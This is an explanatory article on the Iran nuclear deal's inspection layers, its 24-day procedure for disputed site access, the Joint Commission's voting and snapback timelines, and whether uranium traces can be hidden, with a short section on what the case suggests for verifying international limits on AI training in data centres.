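# The Iran Nuclear Deal's 24-Day Access Procedure, Iran's Withdrawal of Monitoring, and What Both Mean for Inspecting AI Facilities

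## What is the Iran nuclear deal, and who inspects what?

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement of 14 July 2015 under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and inspections to check them, in return for relief from economic sanctions. Its eight participants were Iran, China, Russia, the United States, the European Union, and three countries that often acted as a group, the E3 (France, Germany and the United Kingdom). The inspector was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate, UN-linked organisation in Vienna that checks nuclear sites around the world. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes the deal as "effectively no longer in force". Two parts of it still matter to people who write arms-control agreements: a procedure that set a fixed number of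 days for settling a dispute over access to a suspected secret site, and extra monitoring rights that Iran granted voluntarily and later withdrew.

### Enrichment and the bargain

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. The operator converts the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it at high speed in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates only a little of the lighter uranium-235 from the rest, so operators connect many of them in cascades. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5% and a weapon needs roughly 90%, but the same type of centrifuge can produce both. Most of the work of reaching 90% is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.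 That would be enough for ten weapons after further enrichment, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters dispatch of September 2026.

The deal's limits were far below that. Its text, an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride for 15 years. Iran could keep 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type at Natanz, its main enrichment site, for ten years. It agreed not to enrich uranium at Fordow, its second enrichment plant, for 15 years. Iran also agreed to rebuild its heavy-water reactor at Arak so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, the other material states use to make nuclear bombs.

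In exchange, the Security Council ended seven earlier resolutions on Iran. The EU lifted its bans on Iranian oil, banking, insurance and much else. The United States stopped applying sanctions aimed at foreign companies that did business with Iran, but kept most of its ban on American companies doing so. This first round of relief came only after IAEA inspectors had confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal. A second round was due after eight years, and after ten the Security Council was to stop considering Iran's nuclear program.

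Both sides described their commitments as "voluntary measures", and each kept a way to stop carrying them out. Iran stated that it would treat new or restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The other participants could use snapback, a rule under which the old UN sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted.

### Three layers of inspection

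The IAEA was not a party to the deal. Hibbs and Persbo (2015) explained in *Verification in Iran*, three weeks after the deal was concluded, that the agency acted on its own legal authority and that most of its work in Iran would be what it had been doing there for years. That work cost about €12 million in 2013, more than in any other state except Japan. Inspectors report to the agency's Director General, who has been Rafael Grossi since 2019, and he reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council.

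A Joint Commission of the eight participants handled disputes under the deal. Each government judged for itself whether Iran was complying, the Congressional Research Service notes, and the Commission did not rule on the question. The other participants did not send their own inspectors, except that a country that sold Iran certain sensitive goods could check how Iran was using them.

Three layers of rules determined what the IAEA's inspectors could see. The bottom layer is Iran's safeguards agreement, a binding treaty that Iran concluded in 1974 under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iran must declare its whole inventory of certain nuclear materials and the facilities that hold them, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they count and measure on site. An attached rule, modified Code 3.1, requires Iran to hand over design information for a new plant as soon as the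 government decides to build it. The older version required this only 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. Iran relied on that version to defend not disclosing Fordow, which it was building in secret until September 2009.

The next layer is the Additional Protocol, a supplement that the IAEA drew up in 1997. A state that applies it declares far more, including research that involves no nuclear material and the early stages of uranium processing. Inspectors also gain "complementary access", which lets them visit sites, including places with no declared nuclear material, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003, followed it voluntarily until February 2006 and has never ratified it. Under the JCPOA, Iran applied it provisionally, meaning before ratification and on terms that let it withdraw, and promised to seek ratification by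 October 2023. Hibbs and Persbo noted at the time that nothing in the deal required the protocol ever to become a legal obligation, and that the other powers were counting on trade and sanctions relief to persuade Iran to ratify it.

The top layer existed only in the JCPOA, in sections N to R of its first annex. It included online monitors that measure the enrichment level of uranium gas as it flows, and electronic seals that signal their status to inspectors. Recordings from this equipment went to IAEA offices inside each nuclear site. Iran also agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors and give them long-term visas.

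Other measures covered the supply chain. The deal required Iran to list every centrifuge rotor tube (the spinning cylinder) and bellows (a flexible joint in the rotor), let inspectors count and number them, and declare the machines that make them. Inspectors would also track uranium ore concentrate from production or import to the conversion plant. A secret enrichment plant needs both centrifuges and uranium, so a reliable count of both makes it harder to equip one unnoticed.

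| Layer | What inspectors got | Status for Iran | Intended duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement | Declared nuclear material and facilities | Binding | As long as Iran stays in the NPT |
| Additional Protocol | Wider declarations, complementary access | Provisional | Until ratification, then permanent |
| JCPOA section N | Online enrichment monitors, electronic seals, long-term presence | Voluntary | 15 years or longer |
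| JCPOA section O | Tracking of uranium ore concentrate | Voluntary | 25 years |
| JCPOA section P | Daily access to Natanz, monitoring of stored centrifuges | Voluntary | 15 years |
| JCPOA section Q | Timed procedure for disputes over undeclared sites | Voluntary | 15 years |
| JCPOA section R | Surveillance of rotor tubes, bellows and the machines that make them | Voluntary | 20 years |

These measures count as voluntary even though the UN Security Council endorsed the whole package. The Council "endorses" the deal and "urges" its implementation, but uses its formula for binding decisions, "Decides, acting under Article 41", only for the sanctions and the trade restrictions around them. The long durations in the table also gave little protection. Iran stopped honouring the JCPOA-only measures in February 2021, five years after they began, including the 15-year commitments and the 25-year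 one on ore.

### Declared and undeclared sites

A declared site is one that the state has reported to the IAEA. Safeguards specialists distinguish between whether what the state reported is true (correctness) and whether it reported everything (completeness). For decades the agency worked mostly on correctness. *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015) describes two failures of this approach. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large weapons programme, much of it at places where routine inspections never went. The second failure was in Iran, which had gone 29 years under its safeguards agreement without a cited infraction. The IAEA made several "transparency visits" there in the 1990s after receiving tips, but confirmed nothing. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed secret nuclear facilities, and intelligence agencies briefed the IAEA on a large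 enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, which inspectors saw in February 2003.

Undeclared sites are harder to inspect than declared ones. At a declared plant, inspectors know the location, have a right of entry and can check what they find against an inventory. To inspect an undeclared site, they must first learn where it is, usually from an intelligence service whose evidence the accused state will call forged. The state can then contest the visit. If inspectors get in and find nothing, they may have gone to the wrong building or arrived too late.

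The safeguards agreement allows "special inspections" at undeclared places, but the IAEA largely avoided them because it considered them too confrontational. The agency's mandate also centres on nuclear material, which makes it narrower than outsiders tend to assume. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, said in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization".

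Cheating would also probably happen at secret sites. Hibbs and Persbo judged in 2015 that diverting enough material from Iran's small declared plants under IAEA monitoring would take many years, if not decades, and that Iran would be more likely to use a separate, hidden supply chain. They added that states seeking weapons have historically avoided using safeguarded facilities for prohibited work.

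The Additional Protocol was the IAEA's main tool for detecting undeclared nuclear activity, and the years when Iran followed it voluntarily give some idea of how well it worked. In early 2004, inspectors using the protocol's complementary access found reprocessing equipment, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. They used that access at six more locations between June and September. Yet Hibbs attributes the most startling discoveries of those years to Iran's own admissions that it had deceived the agency. Iran made those admissions while trying to avoid referral to the Security Council, so the protocol's effect is hard to separate from that of political pressure. Section Q of the JCPOA added a 24-day deadline for resolving disputes when Iran contested a visit to an undeclared site.

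### From 2015 to 2026

Iran and the powers concluded the deal on 14 July 2015, and the Security Council endorsed it six days later. Sanctions relief and the extra inspections began on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the monitoring specific to the deal. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed the cameras and other equipment it had installed for the deal. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed plants since. On 27 September 2025 the earlier UN sanctions returned through the snapback mechanism. On 28 February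 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped nearly all its remaining work in the country. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions.

The last such referral, in 2006, led to years of UN sanctions. This one probably won't lead to much, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against it and both hold vetoes. An AFP story in Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, reported that by mid-November 2026 the only Iranian facility inspectors had recently seen was the Bushehr power plant, which they visited in September.

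Iran was keeping its commitments when the United States left the deal, and until July 2019 the IAEA, the UN, the EU and the remaining governments all indicated that it was complying. A year after the US exit, on 8 May 2019, President Hassan Rouhani responded by invoking the clause about restored sanctions and beginning to reduce Iran's compliance, starting with the limits on enrichment. The E3 denied that Iran was entitled to do this, but the US government has read the clause as Iran does, according to the Congressional Research Service.

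Iran complied with the deal's inspections for longer than it complied with the nuclear limits. In November 2020 Grossi still reported no change in Iran's cooperation with JCPOA monitoring, but three months later Iran withdrew that cooperation. Iran did this because of a dispute about sanctions, in which monitoring was one of the things it could take back, rather than because of a quarrel over access to a building.

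### Why designers of AI agreements study the case

At Russia's insistence, the deal says that it sets no precedent for any other state, but people who think about international limits on artificial intelligence study it because they face similar inspection problems. The most capable AI systems are made in data centres, large buildings full of networked computers. The most important components are AI chips, processors designed for the bulk arithmetic these systems need. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and it can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Its size is measured by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, it takes. The resulting model is a file of numbers, called the model weights, which its holder can copy or delete. If governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, inspectors would want to count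 the chips in declared data centres, much as they counted centrifuges at Natanz. They would also want access to undeclared buildings before the owners could clear them out, and they would depend on monitoring devices that the host state could ask them to remove. Iran agreed in writing to a version of each of these arrangements, with dates attached, so AI proposals can be checked against that record. Uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up long afterwards, but it is far from clear that a finished training run leaves anything comparable, which weakens the comparison.

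## How does the 24-day access procedure work?

The 24-day procedure replaced a much stronger demand. During the negotiations, some officials and outside observers wanted inspectors to be free to enter any site in Iran at any time. In April 2015, the press reported that the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, expected such access. Three months later, as Hibbs and Persbo recount, Secretary of State John Kerry denied that the negotiators had ever discussed it, and US officials told reporters that unrestricted inspection is only possible in a country under military occupation. On the day the talks ended, President Obama promised access "where necessary, when necessary". Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, explain that in practice this meant access within 24 days if five participants agreed, and that the arrangement would last 15 years.

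The 24 days cover only the middle of the process. They begin when the IAEA sends Iran a written request for access. Before sending it, the agency has to ask Iran for an explanation, and the deal sets no deadline for Iran's answer. If Iran refuses access, it faces no automatic penalty on day 25. A government that wants to punish the refusal must first go through up to 35 more days of talks and then a 30-day wait at the Security Council. If the talks take all 35 days, UN sanctions would return 89 days after the request.

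### Before the clock starts

The procedure takes up five paragraphs, numbered 74 to 78, in section Q of the text that the UN Security Council endorsed.

Paragraph 74 requires the IAEA to make its access requests in good faith, respect Iran's sovereignty and ask for only the minimum needed to verify the deal. Requests must not be aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities. Iran could cite any of these conditions against a particular request, as Fradkin and Libby warned in *Iran Inspections in 24 Days?*, a hostile Wall Street Journal op-ed. But the military condition restricts the purpose of a request and does not put military sites off limits. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2017) found no exemption for these sites in any of the three layers of inspection rules, although Iranian officials had said publicly that they would keep inspectors out.

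Under paragraph 75, the IAEA tells Iran its concerns about an undeclared location, gives the basis for them and asks for clarification. The concerns can be about undeclared nuclear material or activities, or about anything else the deal forbids, including work on bomb components that involves no nuclear material. This scope is wider than the agency's usual mandate, which centres on nuclear material.

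Iran then explains itself at its own pace. Fradkin and Libby listed ways Iran could draw this out: it could ask what had prompted the concern, say it needed to send experts to a remote site, or answer in instalments and request clarifications in between. Alterman, in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*, an analysis published by an Israeli think tank, wrote that the deal's general promise of good faith gave some protection. Ten years of silence would clearly break that promise, he wrote, but Iran could delay for a while without breaking it.

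If Iran's explanations do not resolve the IAEA's concerns, paragraph 76 lets the agency request access. The agency must give its reasons in writing and provide "relevant information". Fradkin and Libby complained that the deal does not specify who judges whether Iran's explanations are good enough. The natural reading is that the IAEA does, because the concerns are its own and it decides whether to request access. But Iran could dispute this, or claim that a request lacked the required information and so had not started the 24-day period.

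*Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter of a guide to the deal, notes that under the Additional Protocol the agency can skip the request for clarification if it thinks a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Section Q has no such exception. But the protocol sets no deadline for settling a dispute if Iran declares itself "unable" to admit inspectors, and neither does the safeguards agreement for special inspections. The IAEA could still use either route under the deal. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected it to try the protocol first and turn to section Q if that failed, which would give the agency a short-notice attempt followed by one with a deadline.

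Only the IAEA can start the procedure. A government with satellite images of a suspicious building has to persuade the agency to request access. Alterman thought people had paid too little attention to the risk that the agency would decline. The Director General decides, under the authority of the Board of Governors, and both the Director General and the Board's members change over time. Governments have some influence over him. They vote on his appointment, and the United States alone was due to pay more than 25% of the IAEA's budget for 2016, while the six powers together paid nearly half.

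Intelligence services, the most likely source of a tip, might also hesitate to help the IAEA. The agency must give Iran the basis for its concern, written reasons and relevant information. Even this partial disclosure could reveal how a service had learned about a site, and it would tell Iran which site was under suspicion. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites* argues that services would hold back evidence if the IAEA had to turn over everything it knew to Iran, but the procedure doesn't require that much.

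The Center also objects that the IAEA bears the burden of proof. The agency does have to justify its request. After that, the burden falls more on Iran, because the test in paragraphs 76 to 78 is whether the IAEA can verify the *absence* of forbidden activity, and an inconclusive answer leaves the concern unresolved.

### From the request to day 24

Once the IAEA requests access, it and Iran have 14 days to agree on what to do. They can agree on a visit, but paragraph 77 also lets Iran propose "alternative means" of settling the matter. The deal gives no examples, but documents, interviews or samples from a neighbouring building would seem to qualify. The IAEA must consider such a proposal promptly but can reject it. The 14 days run from the agency's "original" request, so Iran probably could not restart them by getting the agency to revise it.

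If Iran and the IAEA reach no agreement within the 14 days, Iran is supposed to consult the members of the Joint Commission and settle the IAEA's concerns through "necessary means" agreed with the agency. If there is still no agreement, the members advise on what those means should be. The consultation and any vote together may take no more than seven days, and Iran then has three days to carry out the necessary means. All of these appear to be calendar days, since the deal specifies "working days" elsewhere, for instance in its rules for approving nuclear exports to Iran.

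The total can be less than 24 days. Iran might simply let the inspectors in. Even if it refuses to agree to anything, the Commission can vote on the first of its seven days, which would bring the total down to 18, as NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal* points out. (NIAC is the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group that defended the deal.)

The procedure can also take much more than 24 days. Under paragraph 78, a dispute can reach the Commission if Iran and the IAEA fail to agree within 14 days, or if they agree on an alternative to a visit, try it, and cannot verify that the site was clean. The deal sets no deadline for trying the alternative. Suppose the IAEA requests access on 1 March and accepts an offer of documents and interviews on 10 March. If that work continues until 10 June and settles nothing, the Commission's seven days only begin then, and Iran's three days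 end on 20 June, 111 days after the request. The IAEA can protect itself by refusing such offers or accepting them only with an end date, but it has to insist on the end date itself because section Q doesn't require one.

Iran also might not have to let inspectors in by day 24. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that the Commission can choose a solution that doesn't involve access. Five members could decide that photographs or an interview would be enough. If no proposal gets five votes, the Commission gives no advice, and Iran has nothing to carry out within its three days.

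### Five votes out of eight

The Commission's rules are in *Annex IV*, as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Any participant can ask for a meeting. The coordinator, who is the EU's foreign policy chief, has a week to convene one for most business, but only three calendar days for a dispute over access. Up to three of the Commission's seven days could therefore pass before it meets. The IAEA is not a participant, so it would need a government to ask for the meeting.

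Each of the eight participants has one vote, including Iran, which votes on its own case. Most of the Commission's decisions need consensus, so Iran could block them alone, but decisions on access need only five votes in favour. There is no quorum, so members cannot prevent a vote by staying away. Their absence has the same effect as voting no, however, because the rule requires five votes in favour rather than a majority of those present.

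Insisting on an inspection took five of the eight votes. In 2015 the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU had five votes between them, and Iran, Russia and China had three. The first group could therefore insist on an inspection over the objections of the second, which Alterman describes as the purpose of the rule. If one of the five disagreed, for example because Germany preferred to give Iran more time, the proposal would have failed unless Russia or China voted for it.

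The US withdrawal in May 2018 left the E3 and the EU with four votes, one short of the five required. WorldECR's *Remaining JCPOA signatories affirm commitment to nuclear deal* records that the other seven participants met in Vienna that July. Nothing in the deal lowered the threshold when a participant left. The Commission could change its procedures only by consensus, which gave Iran a veto, and the threshold was also written into paragraph 78 itself.

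| | In favour of access | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2018 | US, France, Germany, UK, EU (5) | Iran, Russia, China (3) | 5 | Passes |
| After May 2018 | France, Germany, UK, EU (4) | Iran, Russia, China (3) | 5 | Fails |

After the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, the remaining Western participants could not win a contested vote on access without the support of Russia or China, even though they still outnumbered those two and Iran by four to three. The United States could not vote from outside the deal. In September 2020 the Commission's chair stated that it "could not be considered as a participant State", according to Crisis Group. The negotiators had designed the voting rule so that Russia and China could not protect Iran, but the US withdrawal removed that safeguard even though the text of the deal had not changed.

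The Commission's work is confidential unless it decides otherwise, and members learn how the others voted only if one of them asks for a recorded vote. Iran Watch's *Iran’s Nuclear Veil* objects that the public might never find out that Iran had limited access to a suspect site. Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to back down, but it also means outsiders can't tell from the Commission's silence whether there has been a dispute.

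### Does "advise" bind Iran?

When Iran and the IAEA cannot agree, the Commission's members "would advise on the necessary means". NIAC treats their advice as a binding decision and refusal to follow it as a violation in itself. Chin and Lincy call it a "ruling", and *Inspections and Monitoring* describes Iran as implementing the Commission's "decision". Hibbs and Persbo, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, read the wording more cautiously, as suggesting that the powers would not decide for themselves what Iran had to do.

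Fradkin and Libby went further, arguing that a right to advise on the necessary means is not a right to determine them. They also noted that paragraph 78 first mentions these means as those "agreed between Iran and the IAEA". On that basis, Iran could claim that its three days would not begin until it had agreed to something.

This last step seems wrong. The Commission gives its advice only when Iran and the IAEA have failed to agree. If Iran had to carry out only what it had agreed to, neither the advice nor the deadline that follows it would have a function. Annex IV also states that access matters "are to be decided" by consensus or by five votes, and that wording fits poorly with an opinion that Iran may ignore.

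The annex's wording still gives the cautious reading some support. The same annex gives the Commission the power to "review and approve" reactor designs, new centrifuge prototypes and several other things, but on access it has the Commission "provide consultation, and advise". The negotiators could have used the language of approval for access too, and chose not to. Most likely, they expected Iran to comply but avoided wording that had foreign governments giving it orders about its own territory.

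Whether the advice is "binding" matters little in law, because the deal's commitments are voluntary and no court would rule on what "advise" means. A participant that believes Iran is not meeting its commitments can begin the deal's general dispute process without proving that the advice was binding. The wording would matter more for persuading other governments, some of which might be reluctant to bring back sanctions just because Iran had declined some advice.

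### What follows a refusal

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal's main text set out the dispute process. A participant that thinks Iran has broken its commitments takes the issue to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve it. If the Commission fails, any participant can refer the issue to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Either side of the dispute can also ask for an Advisory Board of three people, one appointed by each side and one independent. The Board can work alongside the ministers or instead of them, and has 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. The Commission then has up to five days to consider the opinion.

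If the complaining participant is still dissatisfied and considers the issue "significant non-performance", it can stop carrying out some or all of its own commitments under the deal, notify the Security Council, or do both. Notifying the Council starts the snapback.

Snapback reverses the usual effect of a veto. A permanent member of the Security Council can normally block new sanctions, but under snapback the old sanctions return unless the Council adopts a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member can veto that resolution. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must, so members can't avoid the vote by staying silent. Snapback brought the sanctions back in September 2025, after a proposal to extend the relief won only four votes, according to UN News' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025).

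The full timetable would look like this if the IAEA requested access on 1 March, Iran refused throughout, and everyone else used all the time available, then moved to the next step the same day.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The IAEA requests access in writing |
| 15 March | 14 | Time runs out for Iran and the IAEA to agree |
| 22 March | 21 | The Joint Commission's time for consultation and advice ends |
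| 25 March | 24 | Access is due; Iran refuses and a participant begins a dispute |
| 9 April | 39 | The Commission's 15 days end; ministers and the Advisory Board take over |
| 24 April | 54 | Their 15 days end |
| 29 April | 59 | The Commission's last five days end; the participant notifies the Security Council |
| 9 May | 69 | If no member has proposed a resolution, the Council's president has to |
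| 29 May | 89 | The sanctions return at midnight GMT |

Iran would have several chances to change its mind and allow the visit. Even after the notification, the sanctions stay lifted if the government that sent it tells the Council within the 30 days that the issue is resolved. A late visit might resolve it, but by then Iran would have had most of three months to remove or hide whatever was in the building.

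The participants can also extend the 15-day stages by consensus. They did so in a dispute that the E3 began on 14 January 2020 over Iran's breaches of the deal. A chart in Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows a first extension on 23 January and an indefinite one on 4 February. Iran cannot impose an extension, because the government that complained must also agree to it. But the 2020 dispute stalled because the governments that had started it were content to let it wait.

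Advice on access takes five votes, but at this stage a single participant can take its complaint to the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that any one permanent member can then force the sanctions back. Without a fifth vote after 2018, France and the United Kingdom could still threaten snapback over a refused inspection, but they lost the milder step of a formal request from a majority of the deal's participants that Iran open the site. The EU has a vote on access but apparently cannot trigger snapback, because the resolution reserves the notification for a "participant State".

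The threat was harder to use because the penalty was so large. The Bipartisan Policy Center predicted that inspectors would avoid confronting Iran over sites they had only vague information about, because the only recourse was to bring back all the UN sanctions and effectively end the deal. "No one would want to cause a diplomatic fracas over a shed," it said. A participant could impose a smaller penalty by suspending some of its commitments and restoring a few of its own sanctions. But Iran had warned that it would reduce its own compliance in response, so even a limited penalty could have caused inspectors to lose access elsewhere.

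Hibbs and Persbo thought that Iran's incentives would change over time but were unsure how. Iran might become more willing to risk a refusal as more sanctions ended, or it might cooperate fully as the restrictions neared their end, to avoid jeopardizing their removal. The access procedure, set out in Section Q, was to last until January 2031, 15 years after Implementation Day. The Security Council resolution that contained the snapback was to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal formally took effect. For the last five years of the procedure, Iran could therefore have refused access without risking automatic UN sanctions.

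### Where 54 and 78 days come from

Critics of the deal in 2015 said the true delay was 54, 63 or 78 days. They were counting the days until Iran would face consequences, which is reasonable, but their calculations differed.

The Bipartisan Policy Center added the 24 days to a 30-day dispute process and got 54 days. That figure is slightly too low because it leaves out the Commission's final five days. The dispute reaches the Security Council on day 59.

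Fradkin and Libby came up with "63 or even 78 days". They did not show their addition, but the steps they describe produce both numbers. They start with the 14 days for Iran and the IAEA to agree. They then seem to count the Commission's seven days twice, once for consultation and once for advice, and leave out Iran's three days, perhaps because they thought those might never begin. That makes 28 days. Adding 30 days of dispute talks and the final five gives 63. The higher figure allows 45 days of talks, with the Commission, the ministers and the Advisory Board each taking 15 days in turn.

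Both choices are hard to reconcile with the deal's wording. Paragraph 78 sets a single seven-day limit for the consultation and "any action by" the Commission's members. Paragraph 36 allows the Advisory Board to work in parallel with the ministers and refers to the stages together as "this 30-day process". Fradkin and Libby's point about the Board's membership is stronger, because the deal sets no deadline for appointing members and no method for choosing the independent one. Iran could therefore argue that the Board's 15 days had not started.

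Their broader estimate, that three months or more could pass between the IAEA's first question and the end of the process, is plausible for a different reason. It covers the explanation stage, which none of the day counts can include. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a more sympathetic account, also concedes in a footnote that the whole procedure will always take longer than 24 days because the initial exchange has no time limit.

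Alterman points out that the deal did not require a participant to seek an inspection before complaining. A government already sure of its evidence could skip section Q and begin a dispute under paragraph 36 immediately. Hickey (2020), in *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, put the minimum time from complaint to the return of UN sanctions at 65 days, or 5 May for a complaint made on 1 March. This route was 24 days faster than going through the access procedure first, but it involved no inspection of the site.

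## Can evidence of a violation be removed in 24 days?

That depends on the violation. Uranium leaves particles that are extremely hard to clean up, and in 2015 even prominent critics of the 24-day limit accepted that Iran could not remove the evidence of a large enrichment plant in that time. They worried that Iran might clear out smaller projects within days, especially weapons work that uses no uranium. Several supporters of the deal agreed that such work was easier to hide, but thought it mattered less.

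### The bargain over "anytime, anywhere" access

Critics judged the final text by the "anytime, anywhere" standard that Moniz had raised in April 2015. Kerry disowned that standard, and an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal pointed out that Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama, had done so too, denying on CNN that the negotiators had ever sought such access.

Iranian officials first declared that inspectors could not enter military sites, and in the negotiations they asked for months of notice before any visit to a suspicious place, according to The New York Times' *Provision in Iran Accord Is Challenged by Some Nuclear Experts* (2015). Albright's testimony to the US Senate, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015), described the 24 days as a compromise between Iran's demand for three months and other governments' demand for a few days at most. US officials told partners who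 found 24 days too long that they could not get anything shorter. Reuters' *U.S., Iran finesse inspections of military sites in nuclear deal* (2015) said the resulting formula gave inspectors strong powers and let Iran save face.

Critics compared the 24 days with the Additional Protocol's 24 hours' notice, while supporters such as Moniz (2015), in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*, compared them with the open-ended disputes possible under the protocol. Both comparisons are fair, but a state with something to hide is the most likely to use all 24 days.

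Albright, a former weapons inspector in Iraq who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, was neutral on whether Congress should support the deal. He accepted that the deal fixed a weakness in the protocol, which gave the IAEA no way to impose immediate consequences on a state that refused access, but he objected that the procedure was too slow. To show that faster access was possible, he pointed out that inspectors had prompt access in Iraq in the 1990s, and that South Africa asked only that they not arrive in the middle of the night. But neither country is a close parallel to Iran, because Iraq had just lost a war, and South Africa had given up its bombs and wanted to prove it.

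Robert Einhorn, who was on the US negotiating team until 2013, told The New York Times that inspections without notice were "clearly not achievable" but that he would have liked a limit shorter than 24 days. He expected Iran to be able to remove evidence of lesser activities in that time, but thought that the more significant the activity, the harder its evidence would be to remove.

Acton (2015), in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, made a different argument for the compromise. He argued that inspectors cannot search every building in a country, so even an unlimited right of entry is of little use without a lead on where to look. He considered the deal's import controls and its tracking of uranium and centrifuge parts more important, because these would produce leads. This is a good argument against treating "anytime, anywhere" access as sufficient, but it doesn't show that delay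 is harmless once inspectors have a lead.

Supporters also expected other governments to watch a site while Iran argued about access. The IAEA could order satellite images, and intelligence services could look for trucks and demolition crews. *Inspections and Monitoring* adds that the agency would probably time its request for when a secret plant was too far along to conceal but not yet operating. It also notes that even if inspectors then found nothing, the United States could conclude from the clean-up that Iran was cheating. Satellite surveillance works for a construction site, but it can detect much less when a few people are working in an ordinary building.

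Delay also weakens deterrence. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director general for safeguards who had dealt with Iran's earlier concealment himself, argued in *Testimony on ‘The Iran Nuclear Deal and Its Impact on Terrorism Financing’* (2015) that the prospect of a snap inspection discourages cheating in a way that a three-week process does not. As a partial remedy, Albright proposed that the other powers respond to any delay beyond 24 hours by slowing nuclear cooperation with Iran and approvals of exports to it, without waiting for day 24.

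### Why uranium is hard to clean up

Inspectors look for traces of uranium by environmental sampling. They wipe surfaces with cloth swabs. Laboratories then search the dust for uranium particles and measure their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. The IAEA first used the method on a large scale in Iraq after the 1991 war, as Hibbs recounts.

The method works because uranium spreads easily and lasts. Machining uranium metal makes dust. When uranium hexafluoride, the gas in centrifuges, leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles that settle in cracks, drains and ventilation ducts. Radioactive decay won't remove these particles in 24 days, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains around ten billion uranium atoms, which is plenty for a modern instrument to detect.

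The isotopes also indicate what kind of work took place. The share of uranium-235 in natural uranium is almost the same everywhere on Earth, so a particle with a much higher share must have been enriched, at that site or elsewhere. Soil contains some natural uranium, so laboratories examine an unenriched particle's chemical form, which can show that someone processed the material.

Inspectors need to find only a few particles, so a clean-up crew has to remove nearly all of them. An Energy Department official compared the task to getting all the grease off a car with 100,000 miles on it. Acton judged that a perfect clean-up would take many months, if it were possible at all. The Arms Control Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites Thomas Shea, a veteran of IAEA safeguards, as saying that 24 days would not be long enough to prevent detection when inspectors request access to a building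 over suspected uranium or plutonium.

Inspectors also need to be able to answer accusations that samples were tampered with. Under the procedure the Arms Control Association describes, they would probably divide the swabs into six packages. The IAEA's own laboratory would analyse three, and two would go to a network of about 16 laboratories in different countries. The last would stay in Iran under a joint seal in case anyone later disputed the results.

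Particles that last for decades are useful as evidence only if inspectors can enter the right rooms and swab the right surfaces. Heinonen asked Congress what would happen if Iran let inspectors in but limited their sampling, or agreed to some requests and refused others.

### What Iran could have hidden

Heinonen agreed with the administration that Iran could not remove a sizable facility in three weeks without leaving traces. But he thought Iran was more likely to cheat on a small scale, for example by making the uranium components of a weapon. Albright listed what Iran could hide, based on his institute's research into how much uranium escapes from centrifuge plants and where sampling had worked or failed in the past.

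| Activity | Albright's judgement for a 24-day delay |
|---|---|
| High-explosive tests for a weapon, without uranium | Iran could probably hide it |
| Small workshop making centrifuges | Iran could probably hide it |
| Tens to a few hundred advanced centrifuges, in a building designed for fast removal | Iran could probably hide it |
| High-explosive tests with natural uranium as a stand-in for bomb material | Difficult to hide |
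| Large-scale uranium conversion | Difficult to hide |
| Plant with thousands of centrifuges | Difficult to hide |
| Reactor or reprocessing plant | Difficult to hide |

There was little dispute about most of this list. The Energy Department official conceded that Iran might at first hide work on explosive triggers, but said the tests would eventually use uranium and scatter it "all over the place". Albright's list also distinguishes tests with uranium from those without it.

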